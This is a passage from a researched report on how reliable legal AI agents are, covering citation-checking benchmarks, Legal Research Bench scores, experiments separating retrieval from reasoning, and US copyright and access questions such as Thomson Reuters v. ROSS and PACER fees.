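The GPT-5 agent found every nonexistent case and every mismatched name. It also found 95.2 percent of the altered quotations and 83.2 percent of the false accounts, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers. Poor access to sources explains much of the low rate for page numbers. Page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

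Some of these results probably overstate how well the systems work. The researchers made up citations to law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th," whereas a chatbot is more likely to invent a plausible page in a real series. Also, 258 of the 300 statements written by language models were false, so a checker that marked them all false would have done well on that part of the test.

Precision also depends on the share of citations that are faulty, which is about a quarter in the benchmark. In a separate experiment in the same study, GPT-5.1 produced nonexistent or mismatched citations 6.57 percent of the time when it drafted legal documents. If Claude Code kept the same recall and rate of false alarms on text with that share of errors, its precision would fall from 76 percent to roughly 41 percent. Most of its warnings would then be wrong, and a lawyer might start to ignore them.

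Missing data caused many false alarms. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. GPT-5 confirmed 40 from other sources, such as opinions that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided, which is often the correct answer when a checker has incomplete data.

GPT-5 also reached the 30-step limit on 29.5 percent of the texts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. It averaged 15.3 steps for a text with three or four citations. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, with over 1,000 citations, would take more than 4,000 steps. That much computation may still be cheaper than a lawyer's time. The agents also found more than ten mistakes that the people who wrote the briefs had missed, including a misspelled *Plyler v. Doe* and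 a citation to volume 587 instead of 567.

The benchmark does not test whether a case is still good law or whether it binds the court. A 2026 brief that cited and described *Roe* accurately would contain none of the five errors.

### When the amendment record is silent

In their November 2026 experiment with replaced Internet standards, Shah and colleagues found that checkers did worse with an incomplete record than with none. The record lacked the replacement for 24 outdated citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these from the documents alone, but only one when it also had the record. Users would have had almost no warning of the errors, because Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma raised no objection to the outdated citations they missed, and Claude raised none to 13 of the 15 it missed.

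Gemini accepted an answer that cited RFC 1142 as current, even though a newer document was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic."

How the researchers presented the faulty record made a large difference for three of the four checkers. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each one caught:

| Checker | "No replacement recorded" | Record labeled an unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
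|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The statement "No replacement recorded" was true, but a true record can still mislead a checker by leaving something out. Citators have the same weakness, since a missing flag may mean either that no court has criticized the case or that one has and nobody has processed that decision.

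The checkers had some reason to rely on the record. Nothing in the basic version of the test suggested that entries were missing, and the record helped with standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Gemini wrongly called 6 of 48 such standards outdated without the record, and none with it.

The reply format may also have hidden some doubts, because the checkers had no option to report a conflict between the record and the documents. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but GPT-5.5 used it for only two, Gemma for three and Claude for none. The experiment does not establish why the checkers deferred to the record.

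### Using one model to check another

A second model adds little if it relies on the same incomplete record as a simple lookup. When the record is missing half of the replacements, a lookup catches 24 of the 48 outdated citations in the full test. With the same record, Gemini caught 25 and Gemma caught 23, while GPT-5.5 and Claude caught 33 each.

Keeping the two checks separate would probably work better. Software could look up the citation in the record while the model compares the documents without seeing the record, and a lawyer could review any disagreement. Shah and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but by their counts, it would have flagged 47 of the 48 outdated citations with either Gemini or GPT-5.5, and 41 with Claude. It would also raise more false alarms. Without the record, the four checkers wrongly flagged six to nine of the 48 standards that had only been updated.

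Checking whether a case has been overruled would be harder than checking whether a standard has been replaced. Most of the replaced standards had almost the same title as their replacements, which made the connection easy to see. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 replacements and Gemma caught 2. The name *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* gives no sign of a connection to *Roe v. Wade*. The experiment also gave the checkers the newer document, whereas a legal checker would have to find the overruling decision itself. It therefore needs a citator or a good search of later cases, and a second model can't replace either.

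A checker should also have to explain its objections. Gemini objected to 22 of 48 answers that correctly cited the current standard, though never for citing an outdated one. A developer who counted every objection as a detected error would badly misjudge the checker.

When a model cites a case for a claim, it could return the exact passage it relies on. Software can then confirm that the passage appears in the opinion, and the lawyer can check the claim against a paragraph instead of the whole case. For the *Perconti* claim, a search would have found no supporting passage. A passage that does appear in the opinion could still be irrelevant, or a later paragraph could qualify it, so the lawyer has to read enough of the opinion to notice.

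Law firms could adapt the deletion test to their own checkers by removing known overrulings from a copy of the citator's data and counting how many the checker still finds. They should use recent and obscure cases, since a checker may identify a famous overruling, such as *Dobbs* overruling *Roe*, from its model's training alone.

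## How reliable complete legal agents are in tests

Dated databases and citation checkers are only parts of an agent, and an error in any part can spoil the answer a client receives. Tests of finished answers show how reliable agents are as a whole. They are also the best evidence on whether access to the law is what limits that reliability.

### Early tests of commercial tools

In the best-known early test, released in 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University examined commercial legal research tools built on RAG, some of which vendors marketed as hallucination-free. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. A separate study found a rate of at least 58 percent for general-purpose models. Comparing the two studies gives only a rough idea of how much retrieval helped, and the tools have changed so much since then that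 the figures are mainly of historical interest.

In October 2025, Vals AI compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT on 200 questions of US law. The AI systems were at least as accurate as lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The market leaders did not take part, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the result is weak evidence about the tools that most large firms use.

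### How Legal Research Bench works

Vals AI's later test, Legal Research Bench, counts an answer as correct only if it is complete. Fifteen practicing attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience wrote and reviewed its 413 questions, including the one about the refrigerated trailers, and spent about four hours on each. They invented the facts to make memorized answers less useful. If the law might change, the question states the date for which the agent should answer. They kept only questions whose answers attorneys could agree on, so the test leaves out negotiation, strategy and advice on unsettled law.

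The agents had three hours per question to use their search and reading tools, which was more than enough. About 95 percent of runs ended within 50 minutes, and no fully correct answer took longer than 1.9 hours.

Each question has a list of items that a correct answer must contain, 9.4 on average and up to 31. The attorneys gave each item a weight from 1 to 3, with at least one 3 for the central conclusion. Drozdov and colleagues report two scores:

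- **All-pass rate:** the share of answers that contain every item and pass a check of their sources. One invalid web address, or one that leads to a different authority, fails the whole answer.
- **Partial credit:** the average share of the available weight that the answers earned.

The language model GPT-5.4 marked the answers. To check its marking, three attorneys marked 341 items from 45 answers. GPT-5.4's marks matched the attorneys' majority view on 87.4 percent of the items, and on whether the whole answer passed in 86.7 percent of cases. The attorneys agreed with each other on an average of 83.4 percent of the items. GPT-5.4 was slightly too strict on individual items, so the published rates may be a little low.

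### What the agents scored

Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. They also ran each model without tools, allowing a single reply from memory. All figures except those for tool calls are percentages.

| Model | All-pass with tools | All-pass without tools | Partial credit with tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 8.7 | 85.4 | 28.7 |
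| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 6.8 | 83.4 | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5 | 7.3 | 85.6 | 52.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2 | 3.4 | 82.7 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8 | 6.3 | 83.2 | 47.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8 | 2.9 | 80.1 | 52.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.6 | 3.1 | 76.8 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2 | 4.1 | 80.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8 | 6.5 | 75.4 | 21.5 |
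| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 2.9 | 75.3 | 112.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3 | 4.1 | 68.8 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6 | 2.2 | 68.0 | 94.4 |

The top three models did clearly better than the rest, but most neighboring models in the ranking were too close to separate statistically, so the exact order means little. Results also varied widely by area of law, with an average all-pass rate of 44.2 percent in health law but only 14.9 percent in family law.

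The missing items were often important. In 29.5 percent of runs, the answer lacked at least one item with the highest weight. Many of the items with lower weights also required a specific statute or controlling authority, so an answer could receive most of the credit and still omit something a lawyer would need.

Newer models generally do better. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues maintain, with 55.77 percent. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 55.29 percent, one question fewer. The leaderboard uses only the 208 questions in the private test set, but these are not noticeably easier, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75 percent on them. The gain of about 12 points therefore seems real. However, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42 percent, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.08 percent.

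Thomson Reuters has also built its own model by further training an open one, Qwen3.5-397B. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports only the model's partial credit on Legal Research Bench, which was 73.4 percent, or 78.6 percent when the model wrote three drafts and merged them into a final answer. Models in the table with partial credit between 68 and 79 percent had all-pass rates of 13 to 28 percent. Thomson's all-pass rate is probably in that range too, well below the leaders' rates.

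The all-pass rate in Legal Research Bench is best understood as the share of answers a lawyer could use without adding or correcting anything essential. The best agent in November failed to meet that standard on 44 percent of questions. The benchmark does not compare agents with lawyers answering the same questions, and a lawyer working alone might also miss one of nine required items.

### Whether the errors are independent

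Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4 percent of the credit but gave a perfect answer to only 42.9 percent of the questions. A simple calculation shows whether its errors were spread evenly. It assumes that:

- every question has 9.4 items
- the model has an 85.4 percent chance of getting each item right
- success on one item does not affect the others
- every answer passes the source check

The expected share of perfect answers is then 0.854 to the power of 9.4, or about 23 percent. The actual share was nearly twice as high, so the errors seem to cluster. The model got many questions entirely right and missed several items on others. Under the same assumptions about length and weight, an imperfect answer missed about 2.4 items on average, compared with about 1.8 if errors had been independent.

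The 23 percent is a rough estimate, because the 85.4 percent is a share of the weight rather than of the items, and the number of items varies widely between questions. If half the questions had 5 items and half had 14, and errors were independent, the estimate would be about 28 percent, because short lists are much easier to complete.

Looking only at questions with long lists reduces this problem. On questions with 13 or more items, the 13 models averaged 15.2 percent perfect answers. If each model had earned its usual partial credit on these questions and made independent errors, the average would have been at most about 6 percent. Errors therefore still cluster somewhat after allowing for length.

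Clustering is unsurprising in law because one mistake can make an agent fail several items. In the trailer case, an agent that fails to recognize a finance lease will probably get both the duty to pay and the warranties wrong. But it could make that mistake because it never found Virginia's definition or because it misapplied it, so one cannot tell from clustering whether retrieval or reasoning failed.

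### What the scores show about access

The strongest evidence that access matters is still that the agents scored an average of 22.5 points lower without their tools. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped 34 points. Even the weakest model with tools scored higher than the best model without them.

The drop reflects more than the loss of access, because the models without tools also had only one attempt, while the agents could work in many steps. Citing a working web address from memory is also hard, but broken links can't explain the whole drop, because partial credit, which depends on the content of the answer, fell by 25.6 points.

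Even with access, the best of these agents failed on 57 percent of the questions. More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 made about four times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8, but its all-pass rate was barely a third as high.

Only 4.3 percent of runs contained every required item and failed solely on the source check. This suggests that fixing citations alone would improve the results only slightly. Retrieval may have caused more failures than these, however. If an agent never finds the controlling statute, its answer will usually lack a required item, and the failure counts as an incomplete answer rather than a bad citation.

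Agents had an all-pass rate of 28.7 percent on questions about whether a rule was still valid or how it had changed, close to the overall rate of 27.2 percent. This is surprising because the agents had no citator. The questions themselves may have prompted them to look for later decisions, which they might not do when citing a case in passing.

The agents did worse on questions that required combining several authorities, for example by comparing states or reconciling conflicting decisions. The all-pass rate was 20.4 percent on these questions, compared with 29.9 percent on the others, and every model did worse on them. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Drozdov and colleagues accounted for the number of required items and sources.

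This looks like a problem of reasoning, but the results for each kind of question are less clear. The lowest rate in this group, 17.9 percent, was for questions about whether courts agree. To answer these, an agent has to find decisions from many courts, so access matters too. Questions that required resolving conflicting precedents had a rate of 25.6 percent, not far below average. There were only about 25 questions of each kind, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

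### An experiment to separate retrieval from reasoning

Legal Research Bench can't show how many of the remaining failures come from retrieval and how many from reasoning, partly because the agents had no commercial citator. An answer that omits a decision gets the same mark whether the agent didn't find the decision, found it but overlooked its importance, or misunderstood it.

A better test would give the same agents the same questions with different levels of access:

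| What the agent receives | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The question alone | What the model can do from memory |
| The current tools | How well it does with free sources |
| The current tools and a commercial citator | How much the citator adds |
| The correct sources mixed with similar but irrelevant ones | Whether it can recognize what matters |
| Only the correct sources, in full | How well it reasons when retrieval is perfect |

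The attorneys have already prepared most of the material, since every question comes with a list of sources, 6.2 on average. If giving Claude Opus 4.8 the correct sources raised its score from 42.9 to 80 percent, retrieval would account for about 37 of the 57 points it lost, and access would be the main obstacle. If its score rose only to 50 percent, most of the lost points would have other causes.

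The experiment would somewhat overstate the value of better databases, because an agent given a short list of the right sources also learns which rules are relevant, and working that out is part of legal reasoning. The result would be an upper limit on what better access could achieve.

Examining the logs of existing runs would take less work. For each missing item, a reviewer could check whether the agent ever retrieved the authority behind it. If it didn't, the search failed; otherwise, the agent misread or ignored the text. This check requires a full audit record.

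### What happened when researchers supplied the right law

Several studies have run parts of this experiment, though on narrower tasks. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model cited the right articles of Polish statutes 70.3 percent of the time when it was given them, and about 47 percent of the time from memory, judging by the counts in the paper. With one of the search methods tested, the model came within about three points of the 70.3 percent, so better retrieval could achieve nearly all of the gain from having the correct articles. Even with the correct articles, the model cited the wrong one for about 30 percent of questions.

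When the model received random articles from the correct statute, its accuracy fell to 37.7 percent, lower than when it received no text. The wrong provisions seem to have displaced correct answers it could have given from memory. A tool that reliably finds the right statute but returns the wrong section can therefore make answers less accurate.

Supplying the law made less difference to longer answers. *GPBam* (2026) tested seven models on exam essays in German public law. Six wrote significantly better essays when given the provisions they needed, though two models from Mistral gained only 3.21 and 2.60 points. Better search tools roughly tripled the share of relevant provisions retrieved, but raised essay scores by at most 4.13 points.

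The same study shows that a search can miss relevant laws even when they are in the database. When the database contained only federal law, the search could not find any state provisions. After state law was added, its first ten results still included only 4.31 percent of the relevant state provisions.

Butler and Butler (2026) make the strongest claim for the importance of retrieval in *Legal RAG Bench*. They wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and used them to test combinations of three search models and two language models. The average share of correct answers ranged from 74 to 94 percent depending on the search model, but differed by only 1.6 points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They conclude that retrieval limits how well many legal AI systems can perform.

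The test's design favors this result because each question, as far as possible, depended on a single passage and used different words from it. This made the search hard and left little information to combine afterward. The two language models were also close in ability. With an OpenAI search model, the systems found the intended passage only 52 percent of the time but answered 76.5 percent of questions correctly, so they often used other passages or their own knowledge. Butler and Butler disclose that they founded the company that makes the winning search model.

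Smaller language models may benefit more from access to legal sources, because larger models can answer more questions from memory. In *Legal-R1* (2026), retrieval doubled the average score of Qwen3-8B on two sets of Chinese legal tasks, from 27.85 to 55.91 percent.

More sources can also introduce new errors. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) measured how well Chinese legal research reports supported their claims and how trustworthy their citations were. When a Qwen model that could already search statutes gained a tool for searching cases, its support score rose from 0.34 to 0.49, but its citation score fell from 0.80 to 0.74. With both tools, it made 146 case citations, up from 4 without any search tools. When the researchers added web search, the support score fell to 0.42.

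Demir ran the opposite experiment by removing the correct source. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose what the cited case had decided. The best of six ordinary language models chose the correct answer 88.2 percent of the time when it was among the five options. Demir then replaced the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these." The models chose a wrong answer for 38 to 86 percent of the altered questions.

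These were mostly inexpensive models with little or no time to reason, so stronger agents may be more cautious. Jev, a more cautious model that returns probabilities instead of text, did better in Demir's test. It chose a wrong answer for only 30 percent of the altered questions, but it rejected the correct answer 26 percent of the time when it was present. So missing sources are especially harmful when a model doesn't detect that they are missing.

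### What a publisher's database adds

The comparison by Chen and colleagues is the experiment closest to the publishers' argument. Thirty-five attorney editors wrote more than 2,000 legal queries and compared answers from two systems without knowing which system had produced which. One system was always the Thomson model with Thomson Reuters' legal databases and news archive, and the other was an OpenAI or Anthropic model with web search.

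The editors preferred the Thomson system in 54 to 64 percent of legal comparisons, depending on the rival, and preferred the rival in 26 to 33 percent. Thomson's advantage was mainly in completeness, where it scored 5.1 to 9.5 points higher out of 100. For legal soundness, the difference ranged from 1.2 points in the rival's favor to 2.4 points in Thomson's. Licensed databases may therefore help an agent find more of the relevant law without making its conclusions much more accurate.

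Chen and colleagues also compared the full system with a version that could search only news. The editors preferred the full system for 57 percent of legal queries and the news-only version for 24 percent. This suggests that legal sources help, but not necessarily that paid ones do, because the news-only version could not search the open web either. The full system also had detailed instructions, which may explain part of the difference. The company was testing its own product, and an independent comparison between a paid database and CourtListener would be more informative.

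### Harvey's benchmark

Another way to reduce the role of retrieval is to give the agent all the documents it needs. Harvey, which builds legal agents, did this in its Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task about the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The agent reviews eight major contracts and related documents, finds clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. The marking scheme has 57 criteria covering nine issues hidden in the files.

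Harvey launched the benchmark without a leaderboard because it expected the tasks to change. Other companies have since run it on a private set of 120 tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, updated on November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3 percent of the criteria but completing only 27.08 percent of the tasks without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 percent of the criteria and completed 16.25 percent of the tasks without a failure.

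Most of the difference between the two kinds of score comes from the number of criteria. An agent with an independent 96.3 percent chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would complete only about 12 percent of its tasks. The task score is also very sensitive to mistakes in the marking scheme. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet, each of which had guaranteed a failure.

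These results show that agents make mistakes even when nobody asks them to search for documents. They don't completely isolate reasoning, though, because the agents had no internet access and had to remember any law that was not in the files. The scores can't be compared with those from Legal Research Bench, which uses different tasks and marking schemes. They also can't be compared with the scores that Artificial Analysis, another testing company, reports for its own version in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), because Vals AI changed some of the software.

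Together, these studies show that poor access clearly causes many errors, especially when an answer depends on one provision. On longer tasks, agents omit points or misapply the law even when they have the right texts, as the Munich study also found with dated statutes. Nobody has yet published the full experiment with current agents on open-ended legal research, so the publishers' claim that access is the main remaining obstacle is unproven.

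### Where errors arise in an agent's work

A correct answer can also hide a faulty process. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, examined the full record of each agent's work instead of only its conclusion. Their test has 3,414 questions on Chinese law and divides errors into two groups:

- **Legal errors** concern the law or its application, such as an invented statute, a missed exception, a wrong deadline or a rule applied to the wrong facts.
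- **Process errors** concern the way the agent worked, such as stopping too early, forgetting an earlier instruction, calling the wrong tool or misreading what a tool returned.

A language model checked each record against a list of possible errors. The results show what kind of error occurred, but not whether it came early or late in the run.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of models and agent software. The best was Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It made at least one error in 89 percent of runs. For every combination, at least 87.5 percent of runs contained a legal error. The share with a process error varied much more, from 46 to 93 percent.

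These rates are far higher than a user would normally see, because the researchers chose hard questions. They kept a multiple-choice or similar question only if six other models had each failed it four times. They also counted a run as faulty if it contained any error. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how often agents fail in everyday work.

On average, 68 percent of runs with a correct final answer still contained a legal error, and 37 percent contained a process error. The share with a legal error was between 61 and 78 percent for every system, while the share with a process error ranged from 7 to 85 percent, depending on the model and the software around it. Better agent software therefore seems able to prevent many mistakes in planning and tool use, but it does much less to correct a model's understanding of the law.

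The main results do not separate tool errors from errors in planning and memory, so they cannot show how much of the problem comes from retrieval. All the agents had search tools, but the study did not test whether supplying the correct sources would have prevented the legal errors.

Agents also made mistakes about both deadlines and how to appeal or seek another remedy in the same run 2.82 times as often as they would have by chance. A lawyer who finds a wrong deadline in an agent's memo should also check the remedy it recommends.

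## Who controls legal data and on what terms agents may use it

Getting the right law to an agent takes permission as well as a good search tool. A court opinion on Westlaw combines material from several authors. Judges wrote the opinion itself. Editors at Thomson Reuters wrote the headnotes, short summaries of its legal points that appear above the text, and they maintain the KeyCite citator. The briefs and evidence behind the decision are in the court's own files, along with the docket, a running list of everything filed in the case. In the United States, an agent's rights differ for each kind of material:

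| Material | Who holds it | Reading | Copying in bulk | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes and court opinions | Governments, with copies at publishers and nonprofits | Often free | No copyright in the text, but a website's terms may forbid it | No copyright in the text |
| Dockets and filings | The courts, with partial copies elsewhere | Often for a fee | Expensive, and some files contain private information | Largely untested, since lawyers may own copyright in their briefs |
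| Headnotes and citators | Publishers | By subscription | Generally needs the publisher's permission | Risky without a license, especially for a competitor |

Contracts matter as much as copyright here. A website's terms of use can forbid a program to download a million opinions that nobody owns.

### The law itself has no owner

Under the government edicts doctrine, American judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their official duties. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to judges' opinions in the 19th century and to a state's annotated code in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* in 2020. Georgia's official code prints the statutes with annotations, including summaries of court decisions about each section. A LexisNexis company prepared the annotations under contract with a state commission. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials,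 put the whole code online, and the commission sued.

The Court ruled 5–4 that Georgia could not copyright the annotations. Although they did not have the force of law, they were ineligible because the commission that counted as their author was working for the legislature. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a citizen reading only the free, unannotated code would not learn that Georgia's highest court had held parts of it unconstitutional. An agent limited to that text would miss the same information. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that 25 other jurisdictions produced annotated codes through similar arrangements, so the ruling threatened a common way of paying for this work.

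The result depended on who the author was. If a publisher's editor summarizes the same decision for a private service, the publisher can still claim copyright in the summary. The rule is also specific to US law. The UK government, by contrast, holds copyright in legislation but lets anyone reuse it under an open license.

Technical standards are harder to classify because private organizations write them and governments then make them binding. A city's building code may require materials to meet a standard from ASTM, which funds its standards work partly by selling copies. UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, posted some of these standards without permission. In 2024 a federal trial court in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes to stop while ASTM's lawsuit continued. The court found that the posting was probably fair use, an exception to copyright that permits some copying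 without the owner's consent.

The appeal went to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Its unanimous decision of April 7, 2026 favored UpCodes. Two months later, in a different case, the lawyer for ROSS Intelligence told the judges that the UpCodes decision required them to "summarily reverse" a ruling that ROSS had infringed the copyright in Westlaw's headnotes, according to the transcript from the Third Circuit (2026).

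The comparison has a weakness. The public needs the standard's text because builders have to follow its exact requirements, but nobody has to obey a headnote, and the opinion it summarizes is available without it.

### How Westlaw's headnotes became training data

The Third Circuit decided ROSS's appeal on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS grew out of a competition in which three computer science students at the University of Toronto used IBM's Watson computer to answer legal questions. Its search engine took a question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, without writing any text of its own.

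The engine had to learn which passages answer which questions. ROSS asked Thomson Reuters for a license to train on Westlaw's content, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts, and Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then obtained its training material from another company, LegalEase Solutions, in the following way:

1. A LegalEase writer took a Westlaw headnote and turned it into a question.
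2. The writer collected four to six passages from court opinions and labeled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant as an answer.
3. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. ROSS converted about 25,000 of these memos into a format its software could read and trained the search engine on them.

Suppose a headnote states that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days unless the lease provides otherwise. The writer would ask whether a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, and Westlaw's link would lead to the passage that answers it. ROSS therefore gained from both the editors' wording and their work in matching each point to a passage.

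ROSS advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023 but revised that ruling in February 2025. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the matching questions and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found that the question was so close to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The appeal concerned only whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether ROSS's use of them was fair.

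### Why ROSS lost

American copyright requires very little originality. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's* (2026) quotes Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's reasons for finding it in Westlaw's headnotes. Editors had to choose which point each headnote would cover and include enough background for it to "stand on its own." The court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy. It also did not rule on Westlaw's Key Number System, which sorts opinions by topic, because ROSS never argued that point.

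For fair use, courts weigh four factors. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, gives a detailed account of how the Third Circuit applied them:

| Factor | What the court found | Whom it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | The headnotes were published and largely factual | ROSS, slightly |
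| Amount copied | ROSS took more than it needed, and each headnote is a complete work | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw | Thomson Reuters |

The dispute over purpose matters most for AI. ROSS showed its users only public judicial opinions, never headnotes, and argued that training a program was a different use from publishing. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that the uses arguably differed slightly, but called ROSS's use "minimally transformative at best" because training was only a step toward a competing research service.

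ROSS also relied on cases that allowed software companies to copy code when this was necessary to make programs work together. The court saw no such need, because ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions it already had. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," Montgomery-Reeves wrote. The amount copied did not help ROSS either. ROSS put its share at 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or roughly 22,000, but the 2,243 covered by the ruling are only about 0.008 percent.

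The strongest objection concerns merger, a doctrine that denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because otherwise the first person to write it down would in effect own the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this doctrine wrong. Westlaw's guidelines lend the objection some support because they leave editors limited room for different wording. Editors are to be accurate, generally follow the court's language and keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible. But editors also decide which points deserve a headnote, and the 2,243 headnotes differed significantly from the opinions, so the editors evidently had some choice.

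The court's reasoning about the market is also open to question. According to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026), the court accepted that a market for headnotes as training data is developing, although Thomson Reuters does not license them to anyone. If a copyright owner can count as harm the fee it might have charged for the disputed use, nearly every such use will appear harmful. The finding that ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw does not have this problem. The decision would probably have been the same without the licensing argument.

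### What the ruling means for legal agents

In a footnote, the court distinguished ROSS's search engine from the generative models at issue in lawsuits against companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A generative model writes new text, so its developer can argue that training serves a new purpose. The decision also binds only the courts within the Third Circuit. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nonetheless expect litigants to try almost immediately to test how far it applies.

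The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, cited the *Thomson Reuters* ruling the next month in a brief against OpenAI in New York. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), from the same organization, warned other AI companies about the ruling.

The footnote may protect a legal agent less than it protects a general chatbot. An agent writes new text, but its developer may sell it to lawyers who pay for Westlaw, and for the same purpose. A court that focused on the final product, as the Third Circuit did, could see the agent as a substitute, while one that focused on the new text could reach the opposite result. No appeals court has yet had to decide which approach applies.

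The case was about training, but most of the systems described so far retrieve sources when they receive a question. If a law firm's agent logs in to Westlaw, reads a headnote and then cites the opinion, the first thing to check is the subscription contract, which may allow a person to run searches but forbid automated ones. An agent that copied thousands of headnotes into the firm's own search index would create a larger risk, because the firm would have a partial substitute for the service.

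Buying training data from another company offers little protection against copyright claims. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for what its supplier, LegalEase, had copied. A firm choosing an agent should therefore ask the developer where its training questions and labels came from. The developer can lawfully produce them from judicial opinions alone, and language models have made this much cheaper than it was for ROSS.

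### The lawsuit over Casetext

Two days after the ruling, a California law firm filed a proposed class action over Casetext, another competitor of Westlaw. Casetext sold a cheaper legal research service with its own citator, and in March 2023 it launched CoCounsel, an early AI assistant for lawyers. Thomson Reuters bought the company later that year for $650 million.

According to LawFuel's account of the complaint, the Rubin Law Office alleges that this was a "killer acquisition," a purchase meant to remove a rival. The firm claims that Westlaw had no generative AI of its own at the time and that Thomson Reuters bought its cheapest serious competitor and shut it down. No court has ruled on these allegations.

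The complaint is consistent with the copyright ruling, because a company can own its headnotes and still break competition law by buying up the alternatives. But the plaintiffs will have to show more than the loss of a product they liked. Thomson Reuters kept CoCounsel as a product, LexisNexis remained a large competitor, and vLex and Paxton introduced new citators in 2024. The case matters for agents because Casetext had already built a large collection of opinions with a citator, which a developer needs to avoid depending on Westlaw.

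### Fees and licenses for public records

Public records can be expensive or off-limits to software even when no one owns the copyright. PACER, the US federal courts' filing system, has long charged 10 cents a page, with a limit of $3 for most documents. Opinions are free, and the courts waive the bill for anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter. These prices suit a person who wants a few documents, but an agent that reads 300 filings of 12 pages each would owe $360.

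PACER also charges by the page for search results, and the $3 limit does not apply to general searches. An agent therefore pays again each time it repeats a poorly worded search. Almost no one could afford to copy the whole system, which holds more than a billion documents. Even at one page each, they would cost over $100 million.

Users challenged the fees in court, and in 2020 a federal appeals court found that the judiciary had spent some of the money on things the law did not allow. The government later agreed to a $125 million settlement, but the fees remained. The Free Law Project works around the fees with RECAP, a browser extension that adds documents its users have bought to CourtListener's free archive. This gives agents good coverage of widely followed cases but patchy coverage of others. Most American lawsuits are in state courts, which run their own systems and set their own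 terms.

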